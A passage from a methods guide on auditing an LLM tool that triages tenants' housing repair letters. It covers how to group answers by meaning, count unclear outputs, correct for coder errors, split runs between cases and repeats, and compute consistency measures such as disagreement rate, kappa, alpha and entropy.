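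*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this two-way test to group answers to the same question. The first answer starts a cluster. A language model then compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new one if it matches none. Semantic entropy is calculated from these clusters and measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

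The test is too strict for the housing audit when applied to whole notes. Note A entails note B, but note B doesn't entail note A, because it doesn't mention the father. The two notes therefore end up in separate clusters even though they have the same verdict. Comparing only the decisions solves this problem.

| Note | Search for "inspect" | Two-way entailment, whole note | Two-way entailment, decision only | Codebook |
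|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inspect | Cluster 1 | Cluster 1 | Inspect |
| B | Inspect | Cluster 2 | Cluster 1 | Inspect |
| C | Inspect | Cluster 3 | Cluster 2 | Unclear |

So the same three notes show complete agreement, complete disagreement or something in between, depending on the method. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case from their data. A model was asked when a television service had launched, and it answered "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others. The method treated these answers as different and wrongly marked the model as uncertain.

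*VISTA* (2026) makes the test more lenient by telling the judge to overlook details and check only whether the core claim of one answer covers that of the other. It also puts all answers linked by a chain of matches into one cluster. If a lenient judge matched the hedged note C both to note A and to a note advising against a visit, opposite verdicts would end up in the same cluster.

Software built for comparing texts makes both kinds of mistake. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested it on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Models trained to detect entailment inflated disagreement, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. Sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers and measure how close these are, concealed disagreement,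 giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Entailment models can also merge answers wrongly. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that one such model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong.

An auditor can test a clustering method by having people mark pairs of answers as same or different and counting how often the clusters agree with them, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does. The paper also reports separate results for questions whose answers all mean the same, which matters because a method that put every answer in one cluster would score perfectly on those questions.

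Long texts also need to be split into separate claims, because two paragraphs can agree on some points and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 model-written biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, collected three new answers to each question, and compared those answers with the claim. They used questions instead of generating the biography again because one version might discuss family where another discussed work.

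Note A contains at least three claims: the banister is loose, the father nearly fell, and an inspector should go this week. Splitting the notes into claims lets the auditor check each one against the letter and find invented and omitted facts. At four claims a note, though, the audit would need 8,000 checks, so it makes sense to check only a sample of notes this way.

### How well automatic scores match people's judgements

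Many researchers score how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into categories or clusters. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested whether such scores match people's judgments. They had three small open models write ten responses to each of 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Then 2,976 people rated pairs of responses on a six-point scale of similarity in meaning, with at least five people rating each pair.

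Wu and colleagues compared these ratings with the automatic scores using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. For pairs of responses, the four scores had overall correlations of 0.71 to 0.75. They did worse on the real users' prompts, where the highest correlation for the Llama model was 0.70, compared with 0.91 on the story questions. When Wu and colleagues averaged the pairs to get a consistency score for each response, the best existing method reached a correlation of 0.80. They concluded that automatic scores were imperfect enough to justify using human judgement more.

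Even a perfect correlation would not be enough to audit verdicts, because it would show that the scores rank responses as people do, but not what share of the responses conflict. Another problem is that people rated overall similarity. Two notes that describe the same banister in the same words are very similar overall, even if only one recommends a visit.

Auditors can also use similarity to grade answers when nobody has the correct ones. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a method called AQER, in which many people answer the same factual questions. AQER converts each answer into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each question to get a stand-in for the correct answer. It then scores each person by how close their answers are to the stand-ins, gives the better scorers more weight in the averages, and repeats until the weights settle. Auditors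 can then grade a language model's answers against the final stand-ins.

On two sets of 15 questions, each answered by 40 people, AQER's scores for the people correlated with experts' grades at 0.95 and 0.92. A language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.89 and 0.79. But AQER can fail when many people give the same wrong answer, and replacing the people with repeated runs of one tool would make such failures likely. All five notes on the warm socket call it a routine repair, so the stand-in answer would too, and every note would get a high score.

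### Notes with no clear verdict

Some notes have no verdict that any coder could find. The model may hedge, contradict itself, refuse the task or stop halfway. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked an extraction program by hand on 500 responses and found that it failed on 1.3%, and that 47% of those failures were responses with several contradictory answers. The researchers left unreadable responses out of their accuracy figures because they considered the models, not the program, to be at fault. For an audit, that is a reason to include them, because the council would receive such notes too.

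Counting outputs as wrong whenever the program finds no answer in them can also mislead. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) compared models' accuracy with and without compressed language. On one science test, the program found an answer in only 49% of one model's ordinary outputs, and this share rose by 39 percentage points after compression. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore came from the program finding more answers, so *CAVEWOMAN* does not report gains where the program found answers in fewer than 95% of the ordinary outputs.

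The safest course is to report the error rate twice, once with unclear outputs counted as right and once with them counted as wrong. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 housing notes are unclear, 15 of them on letters with a hazard and 25 on letters without one. Under the council's rule, all 40 letters go to the repairs queue. The audit therefore counts these notes as "no inspection", so 15 of them are among its 260 wrong verdicts and the other 25 count as right.

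| Treatment of the 40 unclear notes | All errors | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 245 of 2,000 (12.3%) | 65 of 500 (13.0%) | 180 of 1,500 (12.0%) |
| As "no inspection" | 260 of 2,000 (13.0%) | 80 of 500 (16.0%) | 180 of 1,500 (12.0%) |
| All wrong | 285 of 2,000 (14.3%) | 80 of 500 (16.0%) | 205 of 1,500 (13.7%) |
| Left out | 245 of 1,960 (12.5%) | 65 of 485 (13.4%) | 180 of 1,475 (12.2%) |

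The tool misses far more hazards than the council's 2% limit allows, however unclear notes are counted. But how they are counted determines whether the tool meets the 13% limit for false alarms. In this council, an unclear note cannot trigger a visit, so the false-alarm rate is 12%, which is within the limit. If a council sent inspectors as a precaution when a note was unclear, the rate would be 13.7%, which is over the limit, but only 13% of hazards would be missed.

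How unclear notes are counted also affects measures of consistency. If four notes on a letter recommend an inspection and the fifth is unclear, four of the ten pairs of notes disagree when "unclear" counts as a separate verdict, and none disagree when it counts as "inspect".

The auditor should check that the test allowed the same length of output as the council does before blaming the tool for unfinished notes. In one of Verma's tests, a 256-token limit cut off 59% of the responses, and accuracy was 52%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost all the responses finished, and accuracy was 93%. The auditor also should not rerun unclear notes until a clear one appears, unless the council's own system does that.

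### Testing the coder

A coder's mistakes can make identical verdicts look different. Take a coder that errs on 3% of notes, at random, by swapping "inspect" and "no inspection". Two notes with the same verdict get different codes if the coder errs on exactly one of them:

2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 5.8%

A tool that never changed its verdict would therefore appear to disagree with itself on 5.8% of pairs. With five notes per letter, a letter whose verdict never changed would have a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵ − 0.03⁵) of showing at least one mismatch. The share of flags would rise only from 30% to 31.2%, because the coder would miss 18 of the 600 real flags and add 42 false ones, making 624. The measured error rate would rise from 13% to 15.2%.

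If the coder's error rate is known, the auditor can work backwards. Let c be the disagreement that the coder creates between identical verdicts, here 5.8%. For two possible verdicts and random errors,

true disagreement = (measured disagreement − c) ÷ (1 − 2c)

A measured rate of 20% would then mean a true rate of about 16%.

To measure how much the coder varies, the auditor can have it code the same notes twice. Any difference must come from the coder rather than the tool, because the text is the same both times. A consistent coder can still be wrong, however. A rule that always misses "a visit is advisable" gives the same code every time, but it creates a false disagreement whenever another note on the same letter reads "send an inspector". If all five notes contain "advisable", the rule creates no disagreement but gets all five verdicts wrong. Errors tied to particular wording therefore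 violate the assumption behind the formula.

The auditor can catch these errors by comparing the coder's codes with human ones. For example, two people could code all five notes on each of 40 randomly chosen letters, settling their differences by discussion. The auditor could then subtract the disagreement among the notes under the human codes from the disagreement under the coder's codes. This directly estimates how much disagreement the coder adds, without assuming that its errors are random. A sample of 200 notes gives only a rough answer. If the coder got six of them wrong, its error rate could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 6.4%. Even if the errors were random, the coder could be creating disagreement on 3% to 12% of identical pairs.

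A coder with good overall accuracy can still make far more errors on one group of responses than on another. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked a coder that looked for unsupported claims in 288 responses to six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that spread, but a separate test on 300 matched cases showed a real distortion. The coder's verdicts showed one prompt raising the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points, while the reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points. An auditor comparing two versions of the housing tool should therefore test the coder on notes from both.

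Crayton's reference labels came from another language model. A second model labelled the same 1,200 responses from a written rubric and disagreed on 4.75% of them. Two models that each independently mislabelled 2.4% of texts would disagree about that often, but the comparison cannot detect mistakes that both models made.

Hansen proposes a check that needs no human labels. A model writes new texts from the label alone, and the label counts as valid if these texts resemble the original closely enough. To guard against circular reasoning, Hansen also requires that the model recover the label from its own texts and that texts written from different labels differ clearly. The last requirement is a problem for the housing notes, because two notes about one banister may differ only in whether somebody should visit. Hansen measures resemblance by comparing lists of numbers, and encoders that work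 in much the same way gave contradictory answers a similarity score of 0.91.

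## Choosing how many cases and how many runs

The housing audit consists of 2,000 runs, five on each of 400 letters. If the auditor had instead run the tool once on each of 2,000 different letters, the estimate of how often it flags a hazard would have been about twice as precise.

### The variance of an estimated rate

Each letter has a flag probability, p, the share of runs that would end in "inspect" if the auditor ran the tool on it indefinitely. p is 0.62 for the letter about mould and close to zero for the letter about the warm socket. An estimated flag rate can be off because the auditor happened to pick letters with high or low values of p, or because the tool happened to flag those letters unusually often or unusually rarely in the auditor's runs.

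Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures both kinds of luck. The between-case variance is the variance of p from letter to letter. The within-case variance is the average across letters of p(1 − p), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. p(1 − p) is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24, for the mould letter and zero for a letter that gets the same verdict every time.

Averaging k independent runs on a letter divides the within-case variance by k. It does nothing to the between-case variance, because all k runs share the same p. Averaging over N randomly chosen letters then divides everything by N:

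variance of the estimated rate = between-case variance ÷ N + within-case variance ÷ (N × k)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for tests of language models. For yes-or-no verdicts, the between-case and within-case variances add up to r(1 − r), where r is the overall rate, so a flag rate of 0.30 gives a total of 0.21. The intraclass correlation is the between-case share of that total. If it is 0.80 for the housing tool, the between-case variance is 0.168 and the within-case variance is 0.042. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, and is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true value.

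| Design | Total runs | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 letters, one run each | 400 | √(0.168/400 + 0.042/400) | 2.3 points |
| 400 letters, five runs each | 2,000 | √(0.168/400 + 0.042/2,000) | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 letters, one run each | 2,000 | √(0.168/2,000 + 0.042/2,000) | 1.0 point |

The 1,600 extra runs on the same 400 letters reduce the standard error by only 0.2 points, and no number of further runs on those letters would bring it below about 2.05 points. An auditor could match the precision of the five-run design by running 476 letters once each.

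An intraclass correlation of 0.80 is realistic for some tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably have helped more at a higher setting. The correlation also depends on the cases, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out. It would be much lower for a batch of only borderline letters.

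Lowering the temperature to remove within-case variance can increase between-case variance. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero triples the between-case variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run per question is exactly as noisy as before, but repeating the runs no longer reduces the noise.

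### Why 2,000 runs are not 2,000 observations

The correct standard error of 2.1 points gives a 95% interval for the flag rate of 26% to 34%. Treating all 2,000 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of √(0.21/2,000), or 1.0 point, and an interval of 28% to 32%. With these figures, 95% intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate only about 66% of the time.

The shortcut fails because verdicts on the same letter largely duplicate one another. If the tool never changed its mind, the four extra runs on each letter would add no information. With k runs per letter, the shortcut understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (k − 1) × intraclass correlation, called the design effect. Here it is 4.2, so the 2,000 runs give about as much information as 476 independent ones. For error rates, the auditor has to calculate this effective number separately for letters with and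 without a hazard.

The cluster bootstrap gives a correct interval without any formula for the variance. It works by resampling whole letters:

1. Draw 400 letters at random from the 400 in the audit, putting each back after drawing it, so that some letters appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all five verdicts with each letter drawn, and calculate the flag rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
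4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Engineers at the job site Indeed simulated a model with a known accuracy of 70% and checked how often various confidence intervals contained that value. With 200 inputs and five runs on each, intervals from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples inputs and keeps each input's runs together, contained it 95.2% of the time. Resampling the runs within each input as well counts the run-to-run noise roughly twice. This made the intervals about 30% wider, and they contained the true value 98.9% of the time.

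For a plain rate, the auditor can calculate the standard error without the bootstrap by averaging the five verdicts on each letter and dividing the standard deviation of the 400 averages by √400. In Indeed's simulation, this worked as well as the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for figures such as the share of "inspect" verdicts that lead to a wasted visit, where the number of "inspect" verdicts also changes from sample to sample.

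Letters can also be related to one another. If thirty tenants in one tower block write about the same leaking roof, the auditor should resample whole blocks. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. Resampling blocks may not be enough when there are only a handful of them. In earlier work by Field and Welsh, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups, consistently underestimated the variance when there were few groups.

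### What repeated runs are for

Suppose one tool always flags the same 120 of the 400 letters and no others, while another has a 30% chance of flagging any given letter on each run. If the auditor runs each letter once, both tools will flag about 120 letters. To measure consistency and tell the tools apart, the auditor needs to run at least some of the letters more than once.

The difference matters if the council plans to act on the majority of five runs. The steady tool would still flag 30% of letters, but the other would flag only 16%. An auditor testing a majority rule therefore has to run the tool on each letter as many times as the rule requires, and count each majority as one verdict.

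That count describes only the majority rule, since a majority and a single run have different error rates. Indeed built intervals from majority verdicts on 200 inputs, and these contained the accuracy of a single run 7% of the time with three runs per input and never with five.

Repeated runs also reveal unstable cases, so that someone can read those letters and see what makes them hard. Two runs on the mould letter would give different verdicts 47% of the time, and five runs would show at least one difference 90% of the time. Rarer slips are harder to catch. If the tool flags a letter once in twenty runs, all five runs will agree 77% of the time.

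Five runs are too few to estimate any one letter's flag probability precisely. For the mould letter, the estimate would have a standard error of 22 points. If every case needs its own reliable score, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) recommends giving more runs to the cases whose scores vary most. An auditor who does this must still average within each letter before averaging across letters, or the letters with more runs will count for more than the others.

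### A small pilot, then a wide sample

For most audits of a flag rate, a sensible plan is to run a few cases several times and then many more cases once. The housing auditor could run a pilot of 60 letters five times each, using 300 runs, and use the other 1,700 runs on new letters. Counting one run from each pilot letter, the sample would be 1,760 letters and the standard error 1.1 points, only slightly larger than with 2,000 letters run once. The pilot also gives a first estimate of the intraclass correlation and early results for a five-run majority.

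Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per case. They found that a pilot of this kind on half of their problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. That is rough, but good enough to decide whether more repeats are worth buying. Their formula for the best number of runs per case weighs the two variances against the two costs:

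best k = √[(within-case variance ÷ between-case variance) × (cost of a new case ÷ cost of a run)]

With the housing figures, the best number of runs per letter is half the square root of the ratio between the cost of a new letter and the cost of a run. Since runs come in whole numbers, a second run on each letter is worth making only if a new letter costs more than eight times as much as a run. Five runs per letter is best when a new letter costs 100 times as much as a run.

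By contrast, Indeed advises starting with three or five runs per input if the budget allows. That suits its simulation, in which the intraclass correlation was only about 0.025 and five runs cut the width of the interval by more than half. With a correlation of 0.80, five runs cut it by 8%. Indeed suggests a pilot where time or cost is a concern, but because the correlation varies so much between tasks, always starting with one seems wiser.

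The auditor should check that the repeats are new runs. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had models score answers three times each and found that the gateway had returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats. These copies made the scores look perfectly consistent, and Anand noticed them only because the log included an identifier for each response.

### When more runs are the better buy

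When new cases are expensive, it is better to run fewer cases several times each than many cases once. Estimating a flag rate requires only letters, but estimating an error rate also requires a reference answer for each letter, and paying an expert to read one letter may well cost as much as 100 runs.

Repeat runs also improve the precision of the error rate more than that of the flag rate. Flags vary between letters partly because only some letters describe hazards, and that part of the variation isn't error. The housing tool's error rate is 13%, so the total variance of its errors is 0.13 × 0.87, or about 0.113. The within-case variance is still 0.042, because a verdict that changes between runs also changes between right and wrong. The intraclass correlation of the errors is therefore about 0.63. Going from one run to five on the same 400 letters reduces the standard error of the error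 rate from 1.7 to 1.4 points, with no extra expert labels.

If a labelled letter costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives about eight runs per letter as the best number for estimating the error rate. Using five runs on the same budget would widen the interval by less than 1%, so 400 letters with five runs each is a reasonable design for measuring errors, though a poor one for measuring flags. How many labels to buy is a separate decision that depends on how precisely the council needs to know the error rate.

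Extra runs are also more useful than extra cases when the auditor cares only about a fixed set of cases. Suppose the council wants to know how the tool does on these 400 letters, perhaps because they are a backlog it has to clear. The result doesn't need to generalise to other letters, so the between-case variance drops out and the standard error with five runs per letter is only 0.5 points. In *New Report*, published in February 2026, the US standards agency NIST calls performance on a fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The shortcut of pooling all the runs gives the wrong interval for both. For the median model that Zhou and colleagues tested, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

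In one intermediate case, the 400 letters are a random sample from the 1,000 that arrived in one month, and the council is asking only about that month. The auditor can then multiply the between-case term by the share of letters left out, 0.6. With five runs per letter, the standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 2.1. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the general formula.

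Running every case in a fixed set once gives a good estimate but doesn't show how precise it is. One run per letter gives the exact flag rate for the tool that always flags the same 120 letters, but the estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points for the tool that flags every letter 30% of the time. An auditor who has run each case only once must report an interval wide enough for both tools.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, get round this by repeating a random part of the set. They estimated the average success rate over 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, using only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They took one run from every task and a second from 220 tasks chosen at random, then used the number of tasks whose two runs disagreed to bound the estimate's error. Compared with picking 1,100 runs at random, this gave narrower intervals on average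 for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

More runs per case can also be the better choice when comparing two versions of a tool. If both versions read the same letters, much of the difference between easy and hard letters cancels out, so run-to-run variation makes up more of the remaining noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, for most pairs of models, run-to-run noise exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, two models that each get about half right must differ by 11 points for a simple comparison to tell them apart. Comparing them question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

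The benefit of repeated runs varies between comparisons, though. In one comparison of two prompts on the same mathematics questions, five runs narrowed the interval for the difference by 54% for Qwen 3 8B but only 3% for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen's difference was tiny and mostly noise, while Gemma did much better with one prompt on nearly every run.

### Prompts, models and judges

So far the only sources of variation have been letters and runs. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends the same arithmetic to others, such as the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. It has two stages. In a generalizability study, the researcher runs combinations of cases, prompts and models several times each and estimates how much variance comes from each source. Some of it comes from interactions, for example if one model is stricter than another only about wiring. In a design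 study, the researcher puts those estimates into a formula to predict the precision of designs that nobody has yet tried. For an average over N cases, q prompts, m models and k runs of each combination:

variance = cases ÷ N + prompts ÷ q + models ÷ m + interactions + runs ÷ (N × q × m × k)

Each source's variance is divided by the number of times the design samples that source. The terms for prompts and models don't contain N, the number of letters, so adding letters cannot shrink them. Estimating the interactions properly requires repeated runs. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that with only one run per combination, nobody can separate a model's consistent response to a particular case from a chance result.

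Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data, in which three models score 120 pieces of student writing five times with each of four versions of the instructions. The aim is to tell good writing from bad, so variance between texts is signal and all other variance is noise. Any one model with one prompt was highly consistent when rerun, typically scoring 0.93 out of 1, but its reliability was only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Five runs would raise that to 0.78, while four calls split between two prompts and two models would raise it to 0.88.

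Kishore invented the variances, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not how large such effects are in practice. Kishore also deliberately made the models, but not the human raters, give extra credit for length, and none of the reliability figures revealed this flaw.

Anand measured the effect of judges in 350,000 real scores that models gave to other models' answers. With a single judge, adding questions improved reliability only up to a ceiling. For MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions for chatbots, the ceiling was 0.80 when Anand considered six current judges and 0.60 when the panel also included three that were weak, old or duplicated. It rose to 0.99 when judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, so the limit came largely from the scoring method. However, choosing between answers introduced a bias toward whichever answer came first.

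Messing applies the same theory under the name "total evaluation error", which covers every source of variation in a test that uses models to score text. In applications to safety and political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were between about two and just over three times as large. Messing projected that, wherever a model did the judging, averaging over several judges would reduce the variance more than any other single change. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, adding test items would have the second-largest effect.

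Larger samples can make this problem worse. Messing had three judge models score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Each judge used five prompts, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the truth. With 100 matches, a 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained that average about as often as it should. With 2,000 matches, it contained the average only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around one judge's scores. A small pilot can show where to put the effort instead. On a multiple-choice test, Messing used one to decide how to divide up the calls, which roughly halved the estimation error at the same budget.

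### What belongs in the interval

The housing auditor can't use these figures to correct the flag rate, because the council uses one model with one prompt and wants to know how often that tool flags a letter. A different model might flag 40%, but that wouldn't change this tool's rate. With the model and prompt fixed, the interval should cover the choice of letters and the variation between runs, and the cluster bootstrap over letters covers both. If the council wanted to claim that any good model would do as well with its prompt, the auditor would have to test several models and include the differences between them in the interval.

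The model that codes the notes is a separate source of error, because it is part of the audit and not the tool. Suppose three equally acceptable coders read the same notes and put the flag rate at 28.5%, 30% and 31.5%. An auditor who picks one of them adds a standard error of about 1.5 points. The total standard error rises from 2.1 to 2.6 points for 400 letters run five times, and from 1.0 to 1.8 for 2,000 letters run once, so the larger sample loses much of its advantage. However, three coders give only a very rough estimate of the error added by the choice of coder. In Kishore's example, the 95% interval for the variance between three models ran from 0.02 to 4.1. Checking a sample of notes against human codes is better if the auditor can afford it, because it can also reveal a mistake that all three coders make.

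Published results often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks models on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns of those tasks. The intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models that are next to each other in the ranking. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects the models to them, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

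If the council also wants the interval to allow for updates to the model, the auditor has to spread the runs over several weeks. Otherwise the claim covers only the version tested.

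## Measuring how consistent the verdicts are

If the council ran its 400 letters through the tool again, about 34 would get a different verdict. If the tool flags a letter with probability p, the chance that one of two runs flags it and the other doesn't is 2p(1 − p). The tool's disagreement rate is the average of this chance over all letters, which is twice the within-case variance of 0.042, or 8.4%.

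Researchers use several other measures of consistency, and they sometimes give two of them the same name. Five letters with five runs each are enough to calculate all of the measures by hand.

| Letter | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of gas in the kitchen | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| Mould around a bedroom window | Inspect | No | Inspect | Inspect | No | Inspect |
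| Dripping tap | No | No | No | Inspect | No | No |
| Warm socket | No | No | No | No | No | Inspect |
| Stiff garden gate | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### Pairs, majorities and unanimous cases

The five runs on each letter make ten pairs. On the mould letter, each of the three "inspect" verdicts differs from each of the two "no inspection" verdicts, so six of the ten pairs differ. On the tap letter four pairs differ, and on the other letters none do. The disagreement rate is the average of 60%, 40% and three zeros, which is 20%. It estimates the chance that another run would have given a tenant a different verdict.

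The flip rate is the share of runs that fall outside the majority for their case. It is 40% for the mould letter, 20% for the tap and zero for the rest, so the average is 12%. A council that acts on a single run would therefore reach a different verdict from one that takes a majority vote 12% of the time.

The same 25 verdicts therefore give 20% if we count pairs of runs that differ, as Ayyagari does, or 12% if we count runs outside the majority, as Yagubyan (2026) does in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The literature uses "flip rate" for both measures, so anyone comparing the two studies has to convert one study's figures first.

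A still simpler measure is the share of cases that get the same verdict on every run. The tool did this on three letters out of five, or 60%. But the share falls as the number of runs rises. Five runs on the mould letter all agree 10% of the time, while ten runs all agree less than 1% of the time. Unanimous shares from two audits can be compared only if both used the same number of runs per case.

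The flip rate also depends on the number of runs, in the opposite direction. Over many runs, 38% of the verdicts on the mould letter would fall outside the majority. A set of five runs gives 29% on average, because verdicts in a small set are often more lopsided than they would be over many runs. The average disagreement rate doesn't change with the number of runs. It is 47% for the mould letter whether the auditor makes two runs or fifty, so the disagreement rate is the best of these measures to put first in an audit report.

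The 8.4% rate still needs a 95% confidence interval, which a cluster bootstrap over letters provides. With 400 letters and five runs each, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the interval runs from roughly 6.5% to 10.3%. A pilot of 60 letters would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, too large to tell a rate of 6% from one of 10%.

### Agreement beyond chance

A tool that flags almost nothing can hardly disagree with itself, even if it picks the few letters it flags at random. Kappa allows for this by comparing the agreement between runs on the same letter with the agreement to expect from runs on unrelated letters:

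kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The housing tool flags 30% of the time. The probability that two runs on unrelated letters both flag is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that neither does is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Actual agreement is 1 − 0.084 = 0.916. Kappa is then (0.916 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42 = 0.80, so the tool's agreement is 80% of the way from chance to perfect. The intraclass correlation was also 0.80, because for yes-or-no verdicts both measure how much of the total variance lies between letters.

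For the five letters in the table, agreement is 0.80 and the flag rate is 9 out of 25, or 36%. Chance agreement is 0.54 and kappa is 0.57.

Cohen's kappa compares two particular raters and uses each one's own flag rate. Run 1 flagged two of the five letters, run 2 flagged one, and they agreed on four. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56, and Cohen's kappa is 0.55. Runs 1 and 3 agreed on every letter, which gives a kappa of 1. Since the runs are interchangeable, it makes more sense to pool all ten pairs and use one overall flag rate, as the calculation above does. Statisticians call the pooled version Fleiss' kappa. Cohen's version is the right one when the two raters are different people or models. Yagubyan used it to compare two judge models, whose majority verdicts matched on 22 of 29 questions, for a kappa of 0.51.

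Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure is the probability that two of the 25 verdicts, drawn at random without replacement, differ. This is 2 × 9 × 16 ÷ (25 × 24) = 0.48, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.48 = 0.58. With 2,000 verdicts, drawing with replacement makes no visible difference, and the housing tool's alpha is 0.80, the same as its kappa.

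Alpha is worth the trouble when the data are untidy, because it can be calculated even if cases have different numbers of usable runs. Many runs may be unusable; in one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of a judge's responses had no readable verdict, mostly because they reached the length limit. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. An auditor might treat "inspect" against "unclear" as half a disagreement and "inspect" against "no inspection" as a whole one. A letter with four "inspect" notes and one "unclear" note would then have a disagreement of 20% instead of 40%. The weights reflect a judgement about consequences, so the auditor should choose them before seeing the results.

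### When flags are rare

Suppose the disagreement rate stays at 8.4% but the tool flags fewer letters.

| Flag rate | Chance agreement | Kappa | Flags that a second run would repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 86% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 58% |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.12 | 16% |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.12 although 91.6% of pairs agree in every row. The last column is a good reason to take this fall seriously rather than treat it as a fault in kappa. In 4.2% of all pairs, half of those that disagree, the first run flags the letter and the second doesn't. These pairs make up 14% of the first run's flags when the flag rate is 30%, but 84% when it is 5%, and at that lower rate most of the inspectors' visits would depend on which run the council happened to use.

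A council that cares mostly about the letters it leaves alone might reasonably prefer the plain disagreement rate. The auditor should report both figures, along with the flag rate. Fixed labels for kappa or the intraclass correlation don't hold when the mix of cases changes. One example is the convention, cited by Yagubyan, that values below 0.60 are "poor to moderate".

The measured consistency of scores also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Yagubyan had the two judges rate each answer from 1 to 10 fifty times and found intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77. A single score typically differed from the judge's average for that answer by about 0.6 points. This modest noise lowered the correlations because nearly all the answers were good, averaging 9.3 or 9.4, and so differed little from one another. A set of answers that ranged from poor to excellent would have raised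 the correlations even if the judges were no more consistent.

### Entropy, for verdicts and for meanings

Entropy measures how widely the verdicts on a case spread over the categories. The formula uses the share p of runs in each category:

entropy = −(the sum of p × log₂ p over all categories)

Entropy is zero when all runs agree. With two categories, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the runs split evenly. The runs for the mould letter split three to two, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The tap letter has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the average over the five letters is 0.34 bits.

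With only two possible verdicts, entropy ranks letters in the same order as the flip rate and is harder to explain to a housing committee. It becomes useful with three or more, such as "urgent visit", "routine visit" and "no visit". Five runs that split three, two and none have a flip rate of 40%, and so do five that split three, one and one. Their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits, because the two minority runs give the same verdict in the first case and different verdicts in the second. Like the flip rate, entropy comes out too low on average in small samples. Five runs on the mould letter give an average of 0.79 bits, compared with a true value of 0.96.

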